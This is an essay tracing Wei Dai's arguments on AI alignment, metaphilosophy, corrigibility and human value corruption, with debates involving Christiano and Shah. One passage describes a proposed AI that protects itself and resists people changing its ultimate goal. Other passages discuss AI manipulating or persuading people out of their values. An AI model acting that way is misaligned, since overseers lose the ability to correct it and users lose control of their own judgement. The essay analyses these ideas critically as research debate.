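
cousin_it had the opposite view of reflection. A person's grand theory may tell them to kill a whole class of people for the sake of a golden age, and it is their gut feeling that stops them. Dai answered that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience too. He asked readers to imagine that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. Is it wrong to turn the game off? Does it matter whether you save it first, whether you ever intend to start it again, or whether another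 computer is running an identical copy? Few people have a gut feeling that they would trust on all of these, and always leaving the game running is not a safe answer either, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

One reader suggested a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that it is wrong to irreversibly destroy unique knowledge or experience because doing so deprives everyone else of it. Dai replied by describing two computers that have no contact, each containing one creature. One creature can blow up the other's computer for a small reward. It never had access to the other creature's knowledge, so it would lose nothing and the principle would allow it to go ahead, which seems plainly wrong. Dai later came to think that intuition and deliberate reasoning should act as safety checks on each other. This is a sensible compromise, but both can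 fail together, as when someone reasons their way to a conclusion they already wanted.

### Idealised people as the final authority

Dai proposed a hybrid design in which the AI's ultimate goal would refer to the conclusions that a group of idealised people would reach after long reflection. He imagined accurate computer copies of human brains, living together in a familiar and supportive virtual environment where nobody could manipulate them or confront them with situations they were not ready for. Working out their conclusions would take far too much computing power at first, so the AI would also be given a hint that it could make progress towards its goal by learning from actual people. If those people later became corrupted, the AI might by then be powerful enough to work out the idealised group's conclusions without them.

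The design resembles the imaginary person in Christiano's 2012 proposal, but adds a practical way to start. One commenter objected that people in a situation often judge it better than people thinking about it from a safe distance. The journalist Christopher Hitchens defended waterboarding as an interrogation technique until he tried it himself, and then quickly changed his mind. Dai answered that the idealised people could choose to undergo such an experience once they had worked out how to do so safely, and the objector accepted this. A different commenter noted that the copies would share people's weaknesses and might also be inaccurate, so any advantage would come from their surroundings.

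A more basic problem is that the hybrid AI could not be fully corrigible to its operators. Dai wrote that the AI should start protecting itself before it saw any sign of corruption, and should resist any attempt by actual people to change its ultimate goal. If the designers defined the idealised people badly, nobody could correct the definition, which is the danger corrigibility was meant to remove. Christiano answered that an AI can be corrigible to whomever its designers choose, and that actual people may not be the best choice. So an AI could in principle be corrigible to idealised people, but actual people would still have to define them correctly the first time.

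### Questions that are hard to check

Dai also warned that several approaches to alignment would mainly speed up the kinds of intellectual progress that are easy to check. He made the point using the polynomial hierarchy, a classification of problems in computer science that extends the class NP.

Suppose the railway wants a timetable that satisfies a list of rules, and designing one involves twenty yes-or-no choices. That gives 2 to the power of 20, or about a million, possible timetables. Finding a valid one might mean trying them all, but once the adviser proposes one, an engineer can check it in a single pass. This is an NP problem, at the lowest level of the hierarchy that matters here.

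The railway might want a timetable that keeps the trains running under every one of a million possible combinations of breakdowns. Even if the adviser provides the right timetable, the obvious way to check it takes a million passes. If the railway also allows repairs, the question is whether there is a timetable for which every combination of breakdowns has a repair that gets the trains running. With a million possible repairs, checking may take a million passes for each combination, or about a trillion in all.

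Each step up the hierarchy adds another switch between "there is" and "for every". A problem belongs to the hierarchy if the number of switches is fixed in advance. In some board games the number of moves and replies grows with the size of the board, and computer scientists believe that deciding who wins such games is outside the hierarchy.

An argument that insects matter may be like such a game, with no fixed number of objections and replies that would settle it. AI might then bring rapid progress on timetables and much slower progress on whether insects matter. Dai also worried that people might not know how to state philosophical progress as a problem of this kind.

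The comparison is an analogy, not a proof. The hierarchy describes how much work the hardest cases need as problems grow, and a hard class also contains many easy problems. Nobody has shown that any question in ethics belongs to a particular level. Dai's last worry seems the most important, because an AI's trainers have nothing to reward unless someone has stated what counts as success.

Dai illustrated the practical danger with a world that has not yet invented nuclear weapons. Someone builds an aligned AI that is excellent at designing them and only slightly better than people at everything else. Nobody wants the weapons, but if more than one country has the AI, the weapons probably arrive sooner. A reader suggested that a corrigible AI would acquire the missing skills to serve its user better. Dai replied that one could try that, or build an AI that was especially good at making agreements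 with other AIs, but if everything else failed, people might have to stop developing AI.

Christiano partly agreed. In the comments on Armstrong (2018), *The limits of corrigibility*, he said that AI might be better at tasks with quick feedback than at tasks without it. He added that he usually listed this problem prominently among those that alignment leaves unsolved.

### How values go wrong by accident and on purpose

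Value corruption can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the minister asks her adviser to help her find out what she really thinks about insects. The adviser tries thousands of arguments and keeps those she finds most convincing on reflection. Although the adviser is trying to help, its search could pick out a wrong argument that exploits a weakness in how she thinks. Dai compared this to looking for adversarial examples to a person's values. He also feared that AI would give people power, or put them in new situations, faster than their moral ideas could keep up.

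An insect-farming company might deliberately corrupt the minister's judgement by using its own AI to write to her, arrange for her to meet certain people and supply her friends with anecdotes until she stops worrying about beetles. Dai thought attackers would have an advantage because they can easily measure whether they have succeeded, and so can train an AI to do better. The minister's adviser has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and there is no agreed test for that. The minister could refuse all outside contact, even with other people, since they might be repeating what an AI had told them, but then she would stop learning. People who are certain of a simple set of values lose little by shutting out opposing arguments, so Dai expected them to have an advantage over people who are still unsure.

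One reader asked how a person's values could be mistaken if they are the standard for judging mistakes. Dai had no formal answer, but said that an attitude someone holds because a cosmic ray hit their brain seems more arbitrary than one they have held since childhood or can justify. Another reader argued that if people can never recognise a corrupted value, the problem has no solution, and if they can, their complete values are already immune to corruption and an AI that models them accurately will be immune too. This overlooks people who can recognise a mistake slowly or in good conditions but not at the time. A gambler may realise on Monday that Saturday's bets were a mistake, after the money is already lost.

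### What defenders of corrigible AI replied

The simplest reply is that a cautious person can tell the AI not to influence them this way. Armstrong had argued that nobody could define corrigibility without comparing the beliefs and values an AI had led a person to adopt with some ideal outcome. Christiano thought it was enough to ask what the AI was trying to achieve. If he would object to an AI trying to make him value something without his noticing, an AI that was trying to do what he wanted would not try to do that.

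Dai answered by imagining an honest AI whose slightly biased understanding of moral philosophy gives too much weight to one kind of argument. It tries to make its arguments easy to follow, which also makes them very persuasive. The minister can question it as much as she likes, get honest answers, find nothing wrong and still end up with a false belief. Telling the AI not to manipulate her does not help, because it isn't trying to. The AI might ask her permission before raising a dangerous subject, but the question itself could influence her. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025) raises a different problem, which is that a corrigible AI that understands philosophy better than she does will accept her corrections even when she is wrong.

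Another defender replied that this has little to do with AI, because a question that would corrupt the minister if her adviser asked it would also corrupt her if she thought of it herself. The defender added that she could use the adviser to help develop a theory of value corruption. Christiano thought that compulsory schooling, new kinds of work, weaker family ties and the decline of religion might have caused more changes in people's values that they did not endorse than AI will. He saw no principled reason to expect those changes to be good and the changes from AI to be bad.

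The historical comparison is a fair warning against treating present values as if nothing had ever disturbed them, but it does not show that AI will leave the problem no worse. A person thinks of only a few dangerous questions in a lifetime, whereas an AI could raise thousands in a week. Dai expected AI systems to eventually mediate most conversations between people. Christiano agreed that this would have a larger effect than earlier changes in communication, though an aligned AI would be trying to limit the damage. We can also learn little from the comparison about a rival who shapes every message to suit one minister. Developing a theory of value corruption is itself philosophical work, so the minister would be relying on her adviser for the help she is least able to check.

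Christiano's most useful contribution was to separate two jobs that people do in his plan. Some people train the AI, and designers can choose them carefully, prepare them and limit what they see. This is still difficult. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* describes a dilemma in which an AI that learns from a person in large chunks risks corrupting that person and then learning from the corrupted person, while one that learns in small chunks misses information it needs. Other people use the finished AI, and designers cannot replace them with better ones, because the AI is meant to help them get what they want.

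To help users keep good judgement, Christiano suggested learning more about what corrupts values, building AI that better helps people clarify what they want, choosing safer default settings for technologies that might manipulate people, and giving more influence to wise people. All of these require some idea of what good reflection is like, so people would have to learn more about what corrupts values before they could be confident in the other three.

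People working on alignment mostly agreed that the problem was real and left it for later or for others. When Dai raised human safety problems in a discussion of a research proposal from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, he was told that the laboratory was thinking about them but that the proposal covered only aligning one AI to one user, which the researchers considered the hardest technical part. Dai thought this was an unnatural place to draw the line, since even one user's AI could corrupt that user's values. When he asked Christiano what kind of person should work on human safety problems, Christiano explained only why he himself should not. He said he supported work on the problem but had no doubt that he should continue with intent alignment, where he had built up years of experience that he could not easily pass on.

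## 2019: the argument from philosophical difficulty and the exchange with Rohin Shah

By early 2019 Wei Dai had spent more than eight years making his case in scattered posts and comments. During a discussion of the main arguments for working on AI safety, he noticed that his own was missing from the list and wrote it out in a comment. On 10 February 2019 he reposted the comment as *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* so that people could easily refer to it.

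### Five ways for things to go well

Dai starts from the premise that a good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard. He then lists five scenarios for how people could get those answers, assuming everything else about the AI goes well.

1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy and program that into the AI, which then works out the answers.
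3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or uses simulations of people to answer the questions.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress some time after building AI but before settling space. People then spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with help from AI.
5. AIs are corrigible to their users. Some users care about philosophy, and their AIs keep them safe and get them a fair share of the universe until they find the answers. Enough users care for the future to be mostly good, and nobody's ignorance causes a disaster in the meantime.

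The first three match the designs Dai had compared in 2013. Other people thought of the last two, a long reflection and deferral, and these made him slightly more optimistic. He still thought it would be hard to reach any of the five without something going wrong, because of competition, the difficulty of getting everyone to cooperate, and the human safety problems he had described two months earlier.

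Competition gets in the way of these scenarios, though Dai did not go through them one at a time. A team that waited until it had answered every important question, or until it had a theory of metaphilosophy, would still be waiting when a rival switched on its own AI. A team that simulated philosophers in detail would spend computing power that a rival could use to make its AI more capable. A worldwide halt fails if one large country keeps developing AI. If AIs defer to their users, companies will compete to please the users, and most users may not want an assistant that keeps raising doubts about their moral views.

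A commenter called Gurkenglas pointed out a problem that would remain even without competition. If everyone can do as they like with their share of the universe, everyone might be horrified by what someone else does. For example, a person who concludes that insects matter morally might find that a neighbour has filled a galaxy with beetle farms. Another commenter, avturchin, suggested that people could refuse to act irreversibly on philosophical answers, and let different groups try different answers in different places. He accepted that this would waste enormous opportunities. It would also require people to agree on which acts are irreversible, and Dai had already argued that the answer depends on one's values.

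### What a list can prove

The commenter Shmi wrote that he suspects a lack of imagination whenever someone outside mathematics says there are only so many ways for something to happen. Dai replied that he had listed only the ways he and others had thought of so far. He asked whether it was at least useful evidence of a problem's difficulty that people had worked on it for some time and every plausible approach they found looked hard.

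Shmi agreed that it was, especially when the people who fail have already solved similar problems. After physicists succeeded with electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force, they expected gravity to follow, but half a century later they had made very little progress. But he also gave an example of a theoretical objection that had misled people. In some quantum theories, the calculated strength of a force becomes infinite at a very high but finite energy, called a Landau pole. Shmi said that Soviet physicists rejected the whole approach for years because of this, while others carried on and built the most precise theory in physics, which is still mathematically inconsistent. He suspected that people could likewise make adequate progress on AI alignment without clearing up all the philosophy first.

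The example is good, but physicists could ignore the inconsistency because experiments kept confirming their predictions. Nobody knows what the equivalent experiment would be for a theory of which creatures matter.

The argument also has a weakness that Shmi did not mention, which is that only one of the five scenarios has to work. If each had, for illustration, an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. To be as pessimistic as Dai, one has to think that the same causes would defeat all five. Competition and poor coordination could plausibly do that, since a race that leaves no time to solve philosophy in advance also makes it harder to agree on a halt. The argument therefore depends more on those shared causes than on whether the list is complete.

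One commenter, greylag, did add to the list, suggesting that progress in AI might itself make philosophical problems easier. He or she gave two early examples. Robert Axelrod ran tournaments between computer programs to see which strategies for cooperation do well, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the Game of Life, a simulation with a few simple rules, to think more clearly about free will. Gordon Seidoh Worley replied that these had only made existing ideas more obvious to more people, without resolving the fundamental issues. He suspected that the problem was even harder than anyone realised, and that the best people could hope for was to rule out what obviously doesn't work.

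### A slow method that may work on everything

The same day, Dai posted *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, which is about what an AI would have to learn in order to do philosophy. He describes philosophy as people's way of coping with unfamiliar cases, and says it may work on every kind of problem, but slowly. A person who works on a philosophical problem for a lifetime has little chance of reaching an answer that deserves great confidence. Dai thinks this is why unfamiliar situations are still dangerous for people.

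Because philosophy is so slow, it makes sense to use it to find faster methods. Dai argues that people did this historically. They used philosophy to work out how science should proceed, rather than to settle scientific questions one by one. They similarly used it to work out logic for mathematics and decision theory for individual decisions. Dai suggests that people could now use philosophy to find a faster way of doing philosophy.

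One commenter doubted that moving from philosophy to metaphilosophy makes anything simpler, and said that people wouldn't expect much from someone who can't understand mathematics and decides to work on meta-mathematics instead. Another argued that engineers usually find it harder to automate a skill than to exercise it, and gave walking robots as an example. This commenter thought that a community of philosophers would first have to solve many particular problems, and might then notice that a few techniques had produced most of the solutions. Those techniques would amount to a solution to metaphilosophy.

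Dai replied that a whole class of problems can be easier to understand than one of its members. For example, programmers who give an AI a good decision theory may get the right answer to a complicated decision that they do not understand themselves. He also thought that people already know how to do philosophy, but do it very slowly. His own account of the history partly supports the critic, because people did a lot of successful science before they could say much about why its methods work, and philosophers have fewer successes to study.

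Another commenter compared the plan of building an AI to solve philosophy to passing a hot potato from one hand to the other. Suppose you want to build a superintelligence to find out what conscious experience is. To build it safely, you need to say what people value, which requires assumptions about conscious experience. Those assumptions will probably affect the AI's answer.

### Copying philosophers without understanding them

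Machine learning seems to offer a solution, because engineers often train systems to do things that nobody can describe. Dai considers this under the heading "Replicate the trajectory with ML?" The trajectory is the course human philosophy would take if people kept proposing arguments and changing their minds until, perhaps, they settled on the right answers.

He imagines owning a single General Turing Machine that can solve very important problems he can't solve any other way. It would be best to take it apart, learn how it works and make copies. If that were impossible, he would protect it with many layers of defences. For philosophy, that might mean stopping technological progress, or giving AIs goals that depend on the conclusions of simulated people in a safe virtual environment.

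A third possibility is to train a machine-learning system to imitate the machine's visible behaviour. Dai sees two problems with this. The machine may have hidden internal states that make it very hard or impossible to imitate. And unless someone already understands the machine, there is no good way to tell whether the copy will eventually reach the same answers. A copy could agree with philosophers about everything they have discussed so far and still reach different conclusions a thousand years later.

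To make this more concrete, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities.

- Proposing new ideas, arguments and objections.
- Judging the ones that people have already proposed.
- Changing, as a result of past arguments, how one does the other two.

Suppose a philosopher reads an essay claiming that beetles feel pain and judges it weak. A month later she thinks of a better argument for the same conclusion, and over the next few years she becomes more suspicious of any theory that lets people ignore creatures unlike themselves. A training set might contain her review of the essay and her later article, but probably not the arguments she discarded, and it could not contain the change in her that made her suspicious.

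Engineers could automate only the judging by training a system to predict how philosophers rate arguments, then having a computer search for the argument with the highest predicted rating. Dai thinks there is some chance that this would work, but he can't see how anyone could be confident that leaving out the other two activities would not lead to disaster, especially in the long run. The difficulty is that people have very little data about how philosophers come up with ideas, and cannot observe how they change. The search could also turn up an argument that exploits a flaw in the trained system.

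One commenter was more hopeful and proposed building a series of increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning, testing each against human reasoning it had not seen. People could start to trust the models if, from some point on, the improving models and protected groups of human thinkers kept finding one another's answers acceptable and not disastrous. Dai thought this could lead to good outcomes but was much riskier than either understanding philosophy or protecting the people who do it, because the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody had realised existed or thought to test for.

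The history of philosophy supports him on this. As another commenter recalled, philosophers agreed for about 2,300 years that knowledge is justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier thought of counterexamples. Models trained on philosophy written before Gettier might have agreed with one another and with every living philosopher, and still been wrong.

Another commenter thought that at least the feeling of confusion would be easy to reproduce. If a coin lands heads a thousand times in a row, a Bayesian reasoner becomes almost certain that it always will. If it then lands tails, the reasoner becomes less certain of everything and should bet more cautiously until it has learned more. Confusion may be what this feels like. This plausibly explains surprise about facts, but the insect question can become confusing without anything unexpected happening, because a person can know everything they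 expected to know about beetles and still not see how to answer it.

### Shah's case for relying on corrigible AI

Rohin Shah commented on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* with the opinion he had drafted for a newsletter on AI alignment research. He thought the problem was real and that almost nobody was working on it, but he was unsure how important it was. He was most optimistic that corrigible AI would "just work". He thought that if people solved alignment, and enough of the overseers who direct the AI cared about philosophical questions, they would eventually find the answers. This seemed to him more a question about humans than about AI.

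Dai answered that the plan also needs protection against deliberate and accidental value corruption, and that he had not seen a plausible sketch of how to provide it without solving hard philosophical problems such as metaphilosophy. Shah agreed that corrigibility and good overseers do not clearly deal with deliberate corruption. He saw it mainly as a matter of incentives, which people working on strategy and policy could study and try to change. He expected overseers who care about philosophy to worry about accidental corruption of their values, since many people already did. As long as they told the AI so and were cautious enough, he thought, a corrigible AI would take care not to corrupt them.

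Dai then asked who the overseers were. If several companies compete to sell AI, each has to give its customers what they ask for, so the customers would also have to be careful and philosophically serious. The alternative is for a few companies to agree to keep certain choices away from their users, but Dai doubted that they could stop the technology from leaking or others from reinventing it.

Shah hoped that most of the power would stay with the overseers. Users could hurt themselves, but wider governance would stop them from doing great harm to everyone else. He added that he would be quite afraid of a democracy of users with powerful AI even if nobody's values had been corrupted. Dai pointed out that the arrangement Shah hoped for would give the overseers or their companies tremendous power, which corrupts people in its own way. Shah agreed that this was a problem.

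That concession matters because reducing one danger increases the other. Spreading power among users requires many more people to have good judgement, while concentrating it makes the judgement of a few people more important and gives them more reason to lose it. Shah proposed concentrating power to address the first danger but offered no answer to the second.

Dai also argued that an overseer may want to be cautious without knowing how, and that in a fast-moving world a corrigible AI would have many questions to ask, some of which could corrupt the person answering. Shah did not think these difficulties came from AI, since overseers face them anyway and could use the AI's help to work out what caution requires. He asked why, if unavoidable dangers would threaten an AI still learning to do philosophy well, similar dangers did not already threaten people. He suggested that Dai's arguments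 might show that people are doomed, but not that anyone should put more effort into these problems now.

Dai was making the narrower point that the plan to rely on corrigibility was in serious trouble, so people should look harder at the alternatives. Shah asked whether the same arguments counted equally against the first three scenarios on the list. Dai thought they did not, because an AI that understood metaphilosophy, or that took its final goal from idealised people, could undo the damage once it was powerful enough, for instance by using superhuman persuasion to talk a corrupted user out of their new values.

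This is an advantage, but the AI would be arguing someone out of values they currently hold and want to keep, which is what a corrupting AI would also do. A user could not easily tell whether an AI was correcting their values or corrupting them. The outcome would depend on whether the builders had got the metaphilosophy or the definition of the idealised people right.

### Could people and AI solve metaphilosophy together?

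Shah's strongest suggestion was that if solving metaphilosophy is the most promising way forward, the overseer and the corrigible AI could do it together. He reasoned that whatever people can do about it now should only be easier once they have the AI.

Dai replied that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. If people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, the AI probably won't help much with it, especially compared with how much it speeds up technology. Idealising people might be more of a technical problem, but it might also involve hard philosophical problems, so he wanted someone to find out early. Starting early would also matter because corruption that happens before the AI adopts the new goal probably won't be reversed. For example, if an insect-farming company has already changed a minister's views, she might approve a description of her idealised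 self that holds those views.

Shah read the first of these arguments in two ways. Dai might mean that AI won't help if metaphilosophy is hard. Shah replied that this gives people no reason to work on metaphilosophy now, since it is equally hard whether or not they do. Or Dai might mean that AI won't help unless people have already tried. The only argument Shah could find for this was that the AI might conclude from people's neglect that they didn't care, and they could simply tell it that they did. Shah wrote that if Dai thought corrigible AI could not help with hard philosophical questions, this was "definitely a crux" for him, and he wanted to hear the arguments.

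Another reading of Dai became clearer later in the thread, when he asked how people who had not solved metaphilosophy would know whether an AI was helping them with philosophy or pushing them off course. On this reading, early work matters because people need it to judge the help they get. A minister who has studied how arguments about moral status go wrong can make better use of her adviser's essay than one who has not, whoever wrote the essay. This reading escapes Shah's dilemma, since a person's own understanding does depend on whether they have worked on the subject. It does not show how much understanding people need, or that they could not get it in stages from an honest AI.

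### Whether AI would widen the gap

The disagreement now depended on whether the gap between technology and philosophy would grow faster with AI than without it. Shah had earlier agreed that it would, but he was no longer sure. He realised that he might have been answering a different question, whether technology would advance faster than philosophy, which was easy to believe because it already did.

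Dai first argued that the most obvious way to speed up philosophy with machine learning seemed risky and that nobody had proposed a better one, so people would have to accept either a faster-growing gap or the extra risk. He also repeated his usual point that companies will pay more for technical than philosophical ability.

Shah replied that technology is also hard to automate, because most experiments take place in the real world and produce little data. Philosophy consists largely of writing, much of it on the internet, so it could be easier to automate. He called this a just-so story and did not put much weight on it. He expected little difference because he thought that, if powerful AI came soon, people would develop it somewhat as evolution developed humans, and it would end up with a similar range of abilities. He was thinking of systems such as OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which learned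 to play complex video games, and GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had just announced. He also guessed that the gap might shrink, because animals have some technology but no philosophy, and humans are only just capable of philosophy, which might leave more room for improvement. He described these intuitions as extremely fragile and probably wrong.

Dai answered that scientists and engineers write too, probably at least ten times as much as philosophers. More importantly, they can check their ideas against experiments, practical results and simulations. Even rare checks make it harder for automated research to go badly wrong, so people can push it much harder. Shah replied that the larger volume of scientific writing only continues the present imbalance without making it worse. He accepted the point about checks for systems that learn directly from data, but he thought people would need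 indirect methods such as iterated amplification, because there isn't enough data for direct ones. For those methods, he took Dai's point as a reason to be pessimistic about solving metaphilosophy, but not to expect technology to advance faster than philosophy.

### The gap in numbers

Neither of them said whether the gap should be measured at a given date or at a given level of technology, and some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that technology advances by 10 units a year without AI, and philosophy by 1. In one future, AI makes both ten times faster, and in another it speeds up only technology. Suppose also that at 1,000 units of technology, people can settle other star systems and must decide whether to take beetle farms with them.

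| | Technology after 10 years | Philosophy after 10 years | Gap after 10 years | Year in which technology reaches 1,000 | Philosophy in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| AI speeds up both | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10 | 100 |
| AI speeds up technology only | 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 10 | 10 |

If danger grows with each unit of technology, speeding up technology and philosophy together does no harm. People decide about star systems ninety years sooner, but with the same 100 units of philosophy. They are worse off only if AI speeds up technology alone, because they then have to decide with 10 units.

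If danger depends on how wide the gap is by a given date, speeding up both is almost as bad as speeding up technology alone, because the gap after ten years is 900 instead of 90. This might be the right measure if parliaments, treaties and people's habits change at the same pace no matter how fast research goes. A government that needs ten years to pass a law about a new kind of farm would be far behind in either case.

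A constant yearly risk gives a third result. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a permanent mistake each year from when technology reaches 1,000 units until philosophy reaches 200 units. Without AI, this period lasts from year 100 to year 200, and the chance of a mistake is about 63%. If AI speeds up both technology and philosophy, the period lasts ten years and the chance falls to about 10%. If it speeds up only technology, the period lasts from year 10 to year 200 and the chance rises to about 85%.

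So speeding up both could be harmful, harmless or a great help, while speeding up only technology is bad on every measure. Much of what Shah wrote fits the view that danger grows with each unit of technology. He thought keeping the present balance of effort would not count as favouring technology, and that the basic problem was that progress put people in situations their moral judgement could not handle. Dai's worry about a fast-moving world, in which an AI has to put many questions to its overseer, is partly about how fast things change in calendar time.

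The outcome in this example also depends on how much philosophy people need. If 10 units are enough for a fairly good future, people reach it even when AI speeds up only technology. If the best possible future needs 100,000 units, people will be far from ready in all three cases. William_S, who had drawn this distinction between a fairly good future and the best possible one, accepted Dai's argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, but not as proof that a fairly good future was out of reach without it. Dai answered that more philosophical progress would also be one way to deal with value corruption, which could spoil a fairly good future too, and that he saw few other ways.

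The forecast has remained important to Dai's case. When Forethought interviewed him for its podcast, they discussed whether the wisdom of the most advanced AIs must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.

### Where the two sides stopped

Near the end of the thread, Dai made his largest concession. He could not rule out that AI would develop philosophical ability for the same reason humans did, though nobody understands that reason. Things might then turn out well even if nobody had solved metaphilosophy. But relying on this seemed risky to him, and he asked what people would do if human-level AI arrived without the ability. Shah agreed that this was a strong argument for Dai's position, and their exchange about the gap ended there.

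Shah had also admitted that he had no good arguments for his optimism, and that he had taken it out of his newsletter opinion for that reason. He was still optimistic, and offered one argument, that over the past few centuries philosophical progress seemed to have improved the world faster than technology had put people in situations they could not handle. He immediately saw the flaw in this argument, that people whose ancestors' values had become corrupted would not see it that way.

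In a separate part of the thread, Shah asked whether AI made the problem more urgent without being its primary source, and Dai thought that sounded reasonable. He said that without AI, moral and philosophical progress would have a better chance of keeping up with science and technology, but that he would still be quite concerned about human safety problems.

Shah and Dai never settled which of the five scenarios was most promising to work on. Shah asked Dai to agree that it was corrigibility, but Dai suggested coming back to the question later, and they never did. Dai said he had nothing against people working on corrigibility, and objected only to statements so favourable to it that they would discourage people from examining the alternatives themselves. Shah thought this was reasonable given Dai's beliefs and also given his own, though it was not what he would do.

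Dai was not confident about the alternative either. In the comments on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he wrote that he did not expect anyone to solve metaphilosophy before someone built human-level AI, and that he saw the work as a small chance of a large gain. He also thought somebody had to try, if only to produce evidence that the problem is hard. Without such evidence, he didn't know how to convince people to adopt costly measures such as stopping technological progress, though he did not expect the evidence to be very persuasive.

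## 2019 to 2026: why so few people took up the concern

In 2019 Shah remarked that almost nobody was working on the problem, and this stayed true for years. He made the remark in the comments under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, where he and Dai wrote 22 of the 31 comments and six other people wrote the rest. In September 2023, Dai reported in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* that he had listened to all the recent podcasts on AI risk he could find, and that nobody had mentioned the subject. By then ChatGPT had made AI a public issue, and other areas of AI safety were attracting more money and talent.

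### How small the subject was

As of February 2025, LessWrong's *Meta-Philosophy* tag listed no posts from 2014 to 2017, three or four a year from 2018 to 2022, ten from 2023 and eight from 2024. The last two counts overstate interest in the subject, since the 2023 posts include one that offers 22 axioms "for all existences", which readers voted down to −42 points. But the tag also leaves out some relevant posts, such as Dai's from 2012 about the sanity of a Friendly AI team.

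Dai's 2023 post had 155 points, the highest score under the tag. A score adds up readers' votes, and established users' votes count for more. That is a respectable score, but by the middle of 2026 a post about decision theory that he published twelve days later had reached 239 points, and a survey of alignment and safety research from that November had reached 351. More than six years after Dai posted it, *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* had 66 points. Dai has said that readers usually upvote his posts on the subject but leave few supporting comments, so he can't tell who agrees with him.

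People who surveyed alignment research knew about Dai's work. A review of research from 2018 and 2019 linked to his argument, and the surveys for 2023 and 2025 linked to later posts. But adding a link takes little effort, and Dai wanted people to work on the problem.

### Four people who knew about it

In the 2023 post, Dai described the positions of four people he knew, mostly from private conversations and without giving their names.

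- Person A expects the first human-level AI to develop a big lead over its rivals. If it is aligned, it can quickly find a way to upload people, and then leave the philosophical questions to the uploads.
- Person B thinks that making AI philosophically competent won't be very hard, and has an unpublished idea that B is pretty sure will work, but is too busy to write it up or discuss it.
- Person C spends most of their time on other parts of AI safety, but will at least think about metaphilosophy in the back of their mind.
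- Person D thinks the problem is important and too neglected, but is personally better suited to working on intent alignment.

Only A and B give a reason to think that the problem will take care of itself. A's plan works only if one project stays ahead long enough to invent uploading and the people running it hand over the hard questions. B may be right, but B has not published the idea, so nobody can check it. One reader asked Dai to get hold of even rough notes on it.

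D's answer is much like the one Christiano gave in 2018, and is reasonable for any one person. But if everyone who agrees with Dai is better suited to something else, the problem gets no attention. Dai thought the four positions together fell far short of "humanity has got this handled."

### Reasons to think the concern is mistaken

Connor Leahy, who ran an AI safety company called Conjecture, wrote the longest of the early replies. He said he cared deeply about the subject and was glad that Dai worked on it. But he thought "metaphilosophy" was hopelessly broad, because anybody who thinks hard enough about any problem ends up there by definition. He wrote that a category that contains everything usually means that somebody is confused.

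This complaint about the word is fair. Another commenter similarly advised Dai to start from a set of interesting questions and see later whether they form a natural group. The complaint does less damage to the concern itself, because a minister with two contradictory essays about insects has a specific problem, whatever people call it.

Leahy also thought there might be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Dai had considered this possibility and wished more people would study it. But if it is true, the work may be more urgent. Another commenter pointed out that people could not then leave the question to AI, because there would be no right answer for the AI to find. They would have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before handing anything over to smarter agents. Leahy accepted that this was not an unreasonable position.

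Another comment suggested how the handover might go wrong. Many people in AI safety believe that a powerful AI could have almost any final goal, and will probably end up with a bad one unless its designers find a way to prevent it. The commenter thought the same might apply to an AI's prior and its decision theory. Such an AI could reason without error and still do philosophy in a way its designers would reject.

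Leahy's main objection was that philosophy gets too little feedback from reality. He thought people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they regularly check them against the world, and he gave the example of physicists, who build particle accelerators to understand the fundamentals of reality. He also thought good philosophy should make a person more capable, and he expected to clear up more of his own confusion by building a company than by thinking hard in isolation.

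Dai asked which philosophical questions a company would help with, and who had succeeded this way before. Leahy replied that acting in the world had taught him far more than reading, even about his own values, but he named no philosophical question that this had settled. Unlike a founder whose company fails, a minister who wrongly decides that beetles can't suffer gets no sign that she was mistaken.

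Another commenter connected this lack of feedback to how people do philosophy. In this commenter's view, people learn rules of thumb in areas where they get feedback, then apply them to confusing questions, where the rules sometimes work. Socrates, for example, argued that virtue is probably the same for men and women because strength and health are. Similarly, one argument about rational belief comes from betting, where a person with inconsistent odds can lose money whatever happens. The further people get from the areas where they have tested the rules, the larger their errors are likely to be.

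Dai didn't think this description fit his own work on probability and decision theory. But if it is accurate, it supports his worry more than it undermines it, because AI would put people in many new situations where the rules of thumb are untested.

Another commenter thought Dai overestimated the difficulty because he was confusing uncertainty with indecision. He argued that someone uncertain about the mass of a planet needs more evidence, while someone torn between two incompatible ways of reasoning about ethics may already have all the evidence and simply have to choose, as one chooses between two games. He believed that nearly all the prominent alignment researchers in effective altruism already reason as though there were no objective moral facts, and he expected to be satisfied with the philosophy of an AI that learned from examples they had labelled.

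A philosopher who believes in objective moral facts could reasonably complain that the choice of teachers had determined the answer. The commenter also agreed with Dai that AI might exploit people's weaknesses in philosophy, and that this deserved more work. He doubted only that solving metaphilosophy was the way to deal with it.

Several readers expected a sufficiently general AI to become good at philosophy, because clearing up confused concepts is useful for almost any goal. Dai's replies in 2023 were mostly about how people would use such an AI. Companies train language models partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly, which might replace good philosophy with philosophy that sounds good. Even if a model could produce both kinds, its users would have to know which philosophers to ask it to imitate. If a company found that its finished AI was much worse at philosophy than at other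 tasks, Dai doubted that anyone would tell the investors they had lost their money.

Dai has said that his specific arguments for expecting AI to be bad at philosophy are not very strong. He relies more on a general presumption that people should worry about such problems until they see good reasons not to. He argued that showing the topic does not deserve more attention would require high confidence that AI, people, or both together will find these problems easy, and he did not see how anyone could have that confidence yet. The objections above lower the probability that Dai is right, but none of them justifies that confidence.

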